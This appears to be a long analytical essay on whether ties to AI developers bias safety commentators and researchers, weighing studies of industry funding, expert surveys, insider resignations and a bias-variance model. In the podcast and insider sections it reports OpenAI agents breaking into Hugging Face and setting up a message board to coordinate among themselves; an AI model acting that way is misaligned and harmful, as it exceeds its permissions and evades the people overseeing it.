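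Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. The papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers presumably want to know if their car is dangerous, so their tastes are unlikely to explain the difference.

Fund companies that began advertising in *Money* during the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it than companies that didn't. This counts against the explanation that the magazine's readers had always liked certain companies. Reuter and Zitzewitz can't rule out every alternative to influence, because companies choose where to advertise, but they think the most likely explanation is that advertising influenced the editors, whether or not the editors were aware of it.

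The bias seems to have cost readers little, since the funds listed because of advertising performed about as well as those they displaced. Independence did not guarantee good advice either. *Consumer Reports* accepts no advertising, yet the American share funds it recommended trailed comparable funds by 0.13 percentage points a month, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after Reuter and Zitzewitz adjusted for risk.

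### Social media research

Scientists who study social media depend on companies for data, much as AI evaluators depend on developers for models, and some of the companies are the same. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure policies cover, had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from them or collaborated with their employees.

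They found that 49% of the papers had such ties, but only 20% contained any sign of one. In 227 papers the authors explicitly declared that they had no competing interests, but 42% of those papers had a tie that the policies covered. Most of the 1,210 authors had no ties. A small group with long relationships to the companies appeared repeatedly, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration.

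About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues used the reviewers' rate to estimate how often anonymous reviewers had ties. They concluded that probably at most one paper in five was both written and evaluated independently of industry.

That estimate is less reliable than the 49%, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. It also uses a broad definition of a tie, under which a paper about Facebook counts if one of its authors recently published with a Microsoft employee. But the search also missed many ties. When the team compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

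The tied papers also tended to cover different topics from the untied ones. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines. They were scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which seems more likely to reveal harm caused by a company's own design choices. In research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, ties were about as common as expected by chance. The misinformation group contained nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but its papers were cited half as often on average.

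Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed what scientists wanted to study or supported scientists who already wanted to study users rather than platforms. They compared topics rather than findings, so they have no evidence that authors with ties reported results more favourable to the companies. They haven't released their dataset because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't check how they classified a particular paper.

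West and his co-author Carl Bergstrom disclose some ties to tech companies. West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it, and both belong to a university centre that Microsoft has funded.

### Selection and checkable answers

None of these researchers assigned ties at random, and selection alone can produce very large differences. Suppose 30 of 100 newsletter writers are mild by temperament and 70 are severe. A developer gives previews to 20 of the mild writers and 5 of the severe ones, and the previews don't change anyone's views. Then 80% of the writers with previews are mild, compared with 13% of those without. The odds ratio is 26, higher than the one for meat research.

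Some of the designs deal with this better than others. Comparing a bank's advice on its own clients with its advice on other companies controls for differences between banks, and tracking what changes when a company starts to advertise controls for some long-standing preferences. The comparisons of medical, tobacco and meat research, which produced the best-known numbers, mostly lack such controls.

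The size of the gap varies too much between fields for an average to be usefully applied to AI. One possible reason is that trial authors have to report what a drug trial measured, while review authors can choose which studies to stress. If that is right, ties should matter more in commentary, which has even fewer rules. But an industry can also choose a reviewer who already agrees with it more easily than it can choose a trial's result, so selection would produce the same pattern.

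AI safety commentary is also harder to check against outcomes. Michaely and Womack could compare analysts' advice with share prices, and medical researchers eventually answered the question about passive smoking. Without an answer like that, a gap between tied and untied commentators shows that they disagree, but not which group has departed from the evidence. If Pell writes that a new model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a year passes without one, she may have been right or the world may have been lucky. A rival who put the risk at 5% would also have expected a quiet year, so the outcome does little to show whose estimate was better.

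## What evidence is there about AI commentators and researchers?

Several teams have counted AI scientists' ties to technology companies, compared what company and university researchers study and cite, or asked experts with different employers for their opinions. Most of this work is about scientists, many of whom never comment publicly on AI safety, and very little is about newsletter writers.

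### How common are ties?

The best-known figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had received money or jobs from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could classify 148 of the professors, and 125 of those (84%) had at some point received a grant, an award, student funding or a salary from one of the companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 32 of 33 (97%).

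These percentages leave out the 119 professors who had published too little about themselves to be classified. If none of them had a tie, the share for all 267 would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. For the ethics researchers, the range is 65% to 98%. The definition of a tie is also very broad, because an old student internship counts as much as a current grant. The figures are also out of date, since Abdalla and Abdalla collected them before Anthropic existed.

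Abdalla and Abdalla write that they don't mean to question individual researchers' integrity and can't prove that companies intend to influence academia. They also warn against generalizing from four elite universities. Casper and colleagues reproduce one of the paper's charts with a caption about "the large majority of academic CS faculty", which leaves out the unclassified professors and the restriction to four universities.

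Studies that define industry ties more narrowly find fewer of them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced chatbots. About 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found company funding in the acknowledgements of 10% of papers from ten leading AI conferences published between 2018 and 2022.

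A critic could therefore say that 84%, 28% or 10% of AI research is tied to industry, depending on what counts as a tie and whether the critic counts professors or papers. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, though they add that having one isn't necessarily a problem. By their count, a paper on Finnish grammar with a co-author from a translation firm has a conflict, even if no result could have helped or hurt the firm. They also include 1,574 papers written only by company staff, who aren't outsiders.

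These counts can't show that a tie changed a conclusion. But with ties this common, a government that tried to avoid bias by consulting only AI scientists who had never taken company money might have few people to choose from at the top universities.

### What researchers study and cite

A tie to an AI company could influence which questions a researcher asks, even if it doesn't influence the answers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The team then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight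 areas where AI products already in use could do serious harm.

About 4% of the company papers (67 of 1,527) and about 6% of the university papers (217 of 3,578) matched. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but the universities hardly did better. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 papers on these subjects in just over five years, 26 more than they did.

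The gap also varies across the eight areas. The last column of this table gives the number of papers the companies would have published in each area if they had divided their output among the areas in the same proportions as the universities did.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
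| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Effects on behaviour (such as persuasion and flattery) | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Commercial uses (such as advertising and hiring) | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the entire shortfall. In the other six areas combined, the companies published slightly more than the universities' rate would predict, because they published twice as much as expected about accuracy. Customers complain when a chatbot invents facts, so companies have a commercial reason to study this. Some of the universities have medical schools, which gives their researchers a reason to write about hospitals. The shortage of company papers on misinformation is harder to explain away, but the team didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and Meta's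 social networks are an obvious place to study misinformation.

A keyword search also finds papers that mention a subject without examining its dangers. Only 26% of the medical papers counted as research on safety or reliability, so many of the others may have been about using AI in hospitals. Across the whole sample, 16% of company papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. The team used a model made by OpenAI, one of the five companies, to help decide which papers counted as safety and reliability research.

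Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choice of subjects on both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the researchers passed over misinformation because they feared something worse, not to play down danger. And since the companies' own staff wrote the company papers, the comparison can't show how accepting a grant affects an outsider.

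The citation study by Gnewuch and Ruas comes closer to that question because it identifies papers that acknowledged company funding, regardless of who wrote them. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with no declared funding. Companies may be good at choosing strong research groups, or their money may pay for experiments that others can't afford. Either way, a slant in company-funded work would reach many readers.

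Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as increasingly "insular", because it cites other company-funded papers more often than papers with other kinds of funding. If researchers with company money mostly read one another, they could come to share mistakes even if no one pressured them. But the difference is only about 2%, and papers on very large models would tend to cite each other anyway, because few groups without company money could train such models. The data end in 2022, before most of the current argument about AI safety.

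Funders who worry about AI can also influence which subjects people work on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, who wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The grantmaker Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. He thought this pressure left some of the most useful work undone. The rejection may have affected his view, and grantmakers have to reject weak projects as well as unfashionable ones. Still, a count of ties to AI companies would miss this sort of dependence.

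### Do opinions differ by employer?

The clearest difference in opinion between AI experts at universities and those at private companies comes from a Pew Research Center survey. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

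The question is close to the one that safety commentators try to answer, and the gap of 21 percentage points is consistent with a company salary making people judge companies more favorably. But the gap could also exist because people who distrust companies avoid working for them, or because people inside know of precautions that professors never see. "Private companies" also covers far more than AI developers, so a bank's data scientist would be in the same group as a researcher at OpenAI.

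The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, some of which could matter. In the same survey, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. If men made up a larger share of the company group than of the university group, gender might explain part of the gap between the two.

A smaller survey asked about catastrophic risk directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, mostly academics. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of the statements were:

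| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry seemed a little less worried than academics on the first and third statements, and slightly more safety-minded on the other two. Judging from the published percentages and averages, the industry group had only about 14 people, and a difference of 0.3 between groups of this size could easily be chance.

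The safety researchers stand out much more. Anyone who cites these results as evidence that industry is complacent would have to explain why they aren't also evidence that safety researchers are alarmist, since safety researchers' jobs depend on people taking the danger seriously. Selection could explain their answers just as well, because few people who think the risks are overstated would choose careers working on them. The group had only seven or eight people, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated.

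In August and September 2025, the same researcher and two colleagues interviewed 25 people about the danger that AI systems might take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

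This counts against the view that company staff always play danger down, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased. A forecast of explosive growth can attract investors as well as frighten the public, and people who believe it have a strong reason to join a company that might bring it about. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the split might differ in a broader sample.

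*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, a much larger group than in these interviews. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of the risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was at least 10% if nobody took new precautions. The main results combine all the experts' answers, so they don't show whether people in industry gave lower estimates than the others.

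Saeri and colleagues say that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in combination limits the influence of individual interests. That is true of one person with an unusual slant, but if many of the experts lean the same way, the average will too. The team has put its data online. For anyone who can match the answers to employers, the first of the study's three rounds is the best place to start, because in the later rounds the experts had seen one another's answers and could revise their own, which may have narrowed any gap between people with different employers.

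### A rating that fits both stories

Surveys measure general opinion, but a critic of a particular evaluator needs to look at its published judgements. SaferAI's safety ratings seem a promising case, because its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI rates twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

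The newsletter says that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, but the scores it gives (2.2, 1.9 and "the equivalent of 1.7" out of 5) show only two downgrades. The newsletter has made other mistakes with numbers, so these scores need checking against SaferAI's own ratings.

If the scores are right, people can cite Anthropic's consistent first place as evidence of bias, or the cuts as evidence against it. Suppose the evidence supports a score of 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.5 for its closest rival. A published score of 1.7 for Anthropic would then be too generous, and would wrongly keep it in first place even after the cuts. But the same published scores would be correct if Anthropic deserves 1.7 and no rival deserves more than 1.5.

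An evaluator that wanted to favour a company could lower the company's score slightly without changing its rank, which would make the evaluator look tough without hurting the company much. An honest evaluator would do the same if the company had got worse but was still better than the others. The phrase "the equivalent of 1.7" also suggests that SaferAI changed its scale, so part of the second cut might reflect the new scoring method. It would help to know whether the other companies' scores also fell, and whether raters with no link to Tallinn also ranked Anthropic first.

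### What podcasters said about an AI break-in

The most detailed recent account of commentators in the ordinary sense is Kyle Paoletta's December 2026 article in Columbia Journalism Review. Paoletta describes a group of technology podcasts made by and for people in the AI business, and argues that for two years they treated regulation and the energy use of data centres as side issues.

Some of Paoletta's examples are about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Lawmakers from both American parties called for investigations or legal action. On TBPN, which OpenAI had bought a few months earlier, Jordi Hays said that where there is fear, "there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem". The agents had set up a message board to coordinate with one another, and Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, compared this to Philip II of Macedon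 assembling the army that Alexander the Great later led.

Another example comes from *All-In*, a podcast by four venture capitalists. When an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone, the hosts discussed whether he was part of an organised campaign. One of them, David Sacks, reasonably asked what evidence the researcher had offered that people didn't already have. The speculation about a campaign was much less reasonable because nobody supported it with evidence, at least in the remarks that Paoletta quotes.

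Paoletta's article is a close reading of quotations from these hosts. It gives a good sense of how they talk, and readers can judge the quotations for themselves. But Paoletta chose the quotations, and TBPN alone broadcasts about 15 hours a week, so a critic with the opposite view could probably find a worried remark too. To find out which kind of remark is typical, someone would have to count both kinds in randomly chosen episodes, then do the same for podcasts whose hosts have no stake in AI.

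The remarks are also weak evidence of bias, even if they are typical. Hays may well be right that the break-in will create a market for security products. Patel's interest in how the agents communicated isn't a claim that they were harmless, and his account could leave a listener more alarmed. The *All-In* hosts did pass judgement on a warning, but Paoletta says the show has long favoured rapid, unregulated growth, so the hosts may be investing in AI because they are optimistic about it, rather than optimistic because they invest in it.

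TBPN is the one case where a tie has a clear starting date. Paoletta writes that the show's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and calls this "hardly surprising" now that OpenAI owns it. The purchase would explain the show's views only if the hosts had expressed different views beforehand, and Paoletta doesn't compare the two periods when describing the show. OpenAI might have wanted the show because it already liked what the hosts were saying.

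### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to follow the same AI commentators before and after they gain access to a developer. Nobody seems to have tested whether a news organisation covered OpenAI differently after signing a licensing deal with it, although economists have done similar work on newspapers and car advertisers. All the comparisons by employer or funder described here are between different people at roughly the same time, so it is very hard to separate the effect of a tie from people's reasons for forming it.

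Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they took a company affiliation. They have released their dataset, so another team could start now. The comparison would at least show whether researchers change their subjects or the way they present results when they join a company, though a researcher may also join because her interests have already changed.

Among commentators, TBPN would be the easiest to study first, because Hays and John Coogan were already hosting it before OpenAI bought it in April 2026. Someone could compare how they discussed OpenAI's safety record in the months before and after the sale. Even a clear change would be only a rough guide to how early access to models affects a writer like Pell, because OpenAI now pays the hosts' salaries, while the developer that gives Pell access can only withdraw it.

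## Can people close to developers judge better than outsiders?

The early access that might bias Joan Pell, the invented newsletter writer, also lets her test a model five days before most people can. If she refused it to stay independent, she would lose information, and a reviewer who knows too little makes mistakes even if she is fair. A commentator with ties could therefore be more accurate than one without them, and a developer's own staff, who have the closest ties, could be more accurate still.

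### What insiders can see

Staff at AI developers work with models that the public may never use. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety tests, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Anyone judging OpenAI only by the models on sale would have missed the failed tests.

Staff also know how a company normally behaves. In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes his view that the summer's mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". An outsider could count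 the mistakes that became public but would have to guess whether they were typical.

Outside evaluators can see some of this if a developer gives them access. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and links to an investigation that METR published that August. OpenAI was probably unhappy to see that number published, and nobody could have worked it out by using ChatGPT. Benton isn't a neutral judge of METR's work, because he was about to join the organization.

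Some unwelcome facts can come only from staff. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI much smarter than any human do what people intend. He added that the company wasn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Critics could already point out that Anthropic hadn't published such a plan, but they couldn't rule out an unpublished one.

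But a job at a developer doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics. A billing engineer may know less about a model's failed tests than a METR evaluator who visits for a month.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies should leave. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he grants that they have real reasons to stay, including having "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He says he isn't judging those who stay, but asks them to think honestly about whether they still want to contribute to something that could end in disaster for humanity.

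He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must develop advanced AI before China does, and each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He invites people who leave the companies to help organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

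Most of this is about what safety staff achieve. If Bengio is right, a researcher could estimate the danger perfectly and still do more good elsewhere. His evidence about judgement comes from his own past. He writes that he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and minimized colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Bengio was a university professor at the time, so his account suggests that attachment to their own research can bias people even without a company salary.

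He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who thought the race would happen anyway and kept their heads down. People who feel resigned may judge the danger accurately but stop talking about it.

If many people took Bengio's advice, outsiders would find it harder to interpret what the remaining staff said. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 safety researchers think it is reckless, and 30 of those 40 leave. Their share of the team falls from 40% to 14%, so a journalist who interviews the remaining staff will hear less concern even though nobody has changed their mind. The 30 who left may speak more freely, though. Benton's move to METR takes some inside knowledge to an organisation that can publish it, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

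### Insiders who raised the alarm

In autumn 2026, several safety researchers at AI developers were clearly worried, which suggests that closeness to developers doesn't reliably make people complacent.

Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In a passage Nolan quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Few outsiders could make that comparison from experience, but some critics chose to attack his motives instead.

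Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

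Robinson is the clearest example of someone who became more worried on the job. Josh Marshall, writing in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, is sceptical of both AI enthusiasts and prophets of doom, and says Robinson had roughly the same outlook when he joined OpenAI in 2023. After three years there, Robinson decided he couldn't dismiss the arguments about catastrophe. By contrast, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate show what they believed in September 2026, but not whether they already believed it when they were hired.

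Marshall finds Robinson a useful witness, but wonders whether anyone can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. He thought he heard some of them in the way Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, draws people toward whatever their colleagues believe, so at a company whose leaders think AI might kill everyone, a newcomer who wants to fit in could become more alarmed than the evidence warrants. Marks's remark also has two possible explanations. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or the people who joined early may have been the most worried to begin with and have since had time to rise.

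Companies can also benefit commercially from talking about danger. Transformer calls it "safety-washing" when company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the good guys who must build the technology first. That motive could explain a speech about how powerful AI will be, but it doesn't explain Hubinger's admission well, because a company gains little from telling customers that it doesn't know how to control what it hopes to build.

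Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan also deserves more trust than his 10% risk estimate. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold's objection to the number is a good one. Hubinger probably learns a lot about Anthropic's models from his job, but much less about how governments, rivals and future AI systems will behave over ten years. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more pessimistic than those figures suggest, but researchers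 didn't need to work at Anthropic to give estimates of that size. Gold's objection doesn't apply to the statement about the plan, because that concerns Hubinger's own workplace.

### Who speaks on leaving

Robinson himself remarked that the public resignation had become something of a cliché. Public resignations are a poor guide to what a company's staff think, because people with a warning have far more reason to publish an essay than people who left for ordinary personal reasons.

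Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them think the company is reckless. One in ten of each group leaves during the year, so 10 worried people and 90 others go. Five of the worried people publicly explain why they left, and one of the other 90 publishes a fond farewell. Five of the six statements (83%) are then alarming, although only 10% of the staff were worried and both groups were equally likely to leave.

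Other pressures keep alarmed people quiet. Some have signed contracts that restrict what they can say, and others own shares or want another job in the industry. So neither a wave of resignations nor a quiet year shows how most staff feel. The July letter avoids one of these problems because its signers hadn't left, but its 1,300 signatures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the letter and declined to sign.

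A reader can still learn from an unrepresentative witness by separating testimony from argument. Robinson's claim that hasty work was normal at OpenAI is testimony, so its reliability depends on his honesty and on how much of the company he saw. He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", so he doesn't seem to be speaking out of resentment. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

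His main argument requires less trust in him, because anyone can assess the reasoning without knowing why he left. He wrote that a company which finds problems by releasing products and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and aviation, where layers of safeguards stop one human error from becoming a disaster.

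### One insider or many outsiders

Statisticians have a standard way to compare a well-informed but biased source with a fair but poorly informed one. Suppose commentators are estimating what percentage of a set of dangerous requests a new model will obey. Each estimate equals the true figure plus a constant bias, *b*, plus a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation *s*. The mean squared error is the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Because the random error averages zero, it neither adds to nor cancels the bias in the long run, and the result is simply

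mean squared error = *b*² + *s*²

Estimates can be scored by adding the square of their bias to their variance, with a lower score being better. An insider whose estimates are on average 4 points too low, with a standard deviation of 5, scores 16 + 25 = 41. An unbiased outsider who has only public information, with a standard deviation of 10, scores 100. For anyone who can consult only one of them, the insider is the better choice despite the bias.

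The answer changes when several people's estimates are averaged. If their random errors are independent, high and low errors partly cancel, so the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *s*²/*n*. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone in the group shares.

| People averaged | Insiders' score | Outsiders' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 100 |
| 4 | 22.25 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 20 |
| 25 | 17 | 4 |
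| 100 | 16.25 | 1 |

Once each group has five people, the outsiders' score is lower, and so better, than the insiders'. With 25 people in each group, the outsiders score 4 and the insiders 17. Adding more insiders can never bring their score below 16, the square of their shared bias, whereas seven outsiders are enough to score 14.3.

The insiders are still worth listening to. With 25 people in each group, a reader who gives about a fifth of the weight to the insiders' average and about four fifths to the outsiders' scores about 3.2, slightly better than the outsiders alone.

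If the writers of 25 newsletters attend the same briefings and parties and share a bias of 4 points, most of the error that remains after reading them all comes from that bias. A twenty-sixth newsletter from the same circle can't correct it, though someone who reads them all may feel very well informed.

Outsiders can share errors too. Suppose they get much of their information from one popular blog, so that any two outsiders' errors have a correlation, *r*, of 0.2. The variance of their average is then *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), and 25 of them score 23.2 instead of 4. That is worse than the 25 insiders' score, if the insiders' random errors are still independent. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the size of the insiders' bias or the outsiders' correlation. But the number of commentators who agree is a poor measure of how much evidence they have between them.

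### What outsiders gain from criticism

The arithmetic favored outsiders by assuming they have no bias. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Victor Kumar argues that academic careers reward criticism of AI. He was responding to an open letter that asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. Kumar supports disclosure, but thinks the letter overlooks stronger incentives to criticize AI.

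Citing Peter Königs, Kumar says a journal is far more likely to publish an article that criticizes AI than one that praises it. He adds that grants go largely to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs more research. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike AI, he says, because it has forced them to redesign courses to deal with cheating and may lower the status of people who do intellectual work for a living. He borrows the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. He therefore thinks "a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew the literature" and may even keep it from becoming more lopsided.

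Kumar discloses that he is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no money from the industry. He also discloses that a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation supported his essay. The incentives he describes are plausible, but he doesn't measure their effect. A literature might also be full of criticism because AI causes many problems, and he accepts that the right amount of criticism depends on how harmful AI is.

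Craig Callender, who wrote the open letter with Cailin O'Connor, replied in the comments on their post, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. He argued that a small funded minority can mislead the public even if most of the literature is critical. He said that public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, yet the industry's strategy worked, and that the physicist Fred Singer and a handful of others had a massive effect on the climate debate. He added that industry-funded articles turn up in Congress, in testimony and in the media, where their influence is out of proportion to their number.

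Kumar answered that he had made his remark about a few enthusiasts only to address the worry that industry might flood the field with favourable work. He still thought professional and social incentives distort philosophy more than company money does.

Both could be right, because Kumar mainly describes what philosophers publish and Callender mainly describes what reaches the public. Suppose 95 papers criticize a technology and 5 defend it. A legislative committee that invites one author from each side will hear a debate that sounds evenly split. But Callender's examples are persuasive partly because the tobacco companies and climate deniers are now known to have been wrong. A funded minority can also be right, and in most disputes about AI nobody has the benefit of hindsight yet.

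Groups that warn of catastrophe have incentives of their own. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups and researchers working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which it also funds. If such a group concluded that catastrophe was very unlikely, its donors would have good reason to spend their money on something else. Alarming news also brings these groups an audience. *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

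Bengio has such an incentive too. He writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders, but it has recently won more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany and hopes to raise billions more, which will be easier if people share his fears. But the money can't explain why he became afraid, because by his own account he changed his mind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and LawZero didn't exist until 2025. At most, the money might make it harder for him to change his mind again.

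If incentives like these led all 25 outsiders in the example to overestimate the danger by 4 points, their score would rise from 4 to 20, worse than the insiders' 17. A reader who weighted the two groups equally would then score 1.25, because their opposite biases would cancel. But given what Hubinger and Marks wrote, we can't safely assume that insiders lean toward reassurance. If both groups overestimated the danger by 4 points, the combined score would be 17.25, and consulting more people from either group would barely improve it.

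## How could the effect of ties be measured?

The insiders' 4-point bias in that example was invented, because nobody has measured a real one. But economists and media researchers have found several ways to measure how ties affect journalists and analysts, and most of these methods would also work on people who write about AI. No single study is likely to establish all four conditions for capture, and most studies would need many commentators.

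### Before and after access

The most direct study would follow writers like Joan Pell as they gain early access to a developer's models. A researcher would collect everything they wrote about AI safety in the year before they first got access and the year after, and coders would mark each item as critical or not. The researcher would do the same for similar writers who covered the same companies over the same two years without early access. Writers whom the developer turned down would make the fairest comparison, because they wanted access too.

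Suppose the percentages of critical items come out like this:

| Writers and subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers who gained access, on the developer | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Comparison writers, on the developer | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Writers who gained access, on its rivals | 40 | 37 | −3 |
| Comparison writers, on its rivals | 40 | 38 | −2 |

Criticism of the developer fell by 4 points even among writers without previews, perhaps because its models got safer. It fell by 6 points more among writers with previews, and this gap, which economists call a difference-in-differences, is the estimated effect of access. The last two rows are a partial check on whether the writers with access had become milder about everything. Their criticism of rivals fell by 1 point more than the comparison writers' did, so 5 of the 6 points are specific to the developer.

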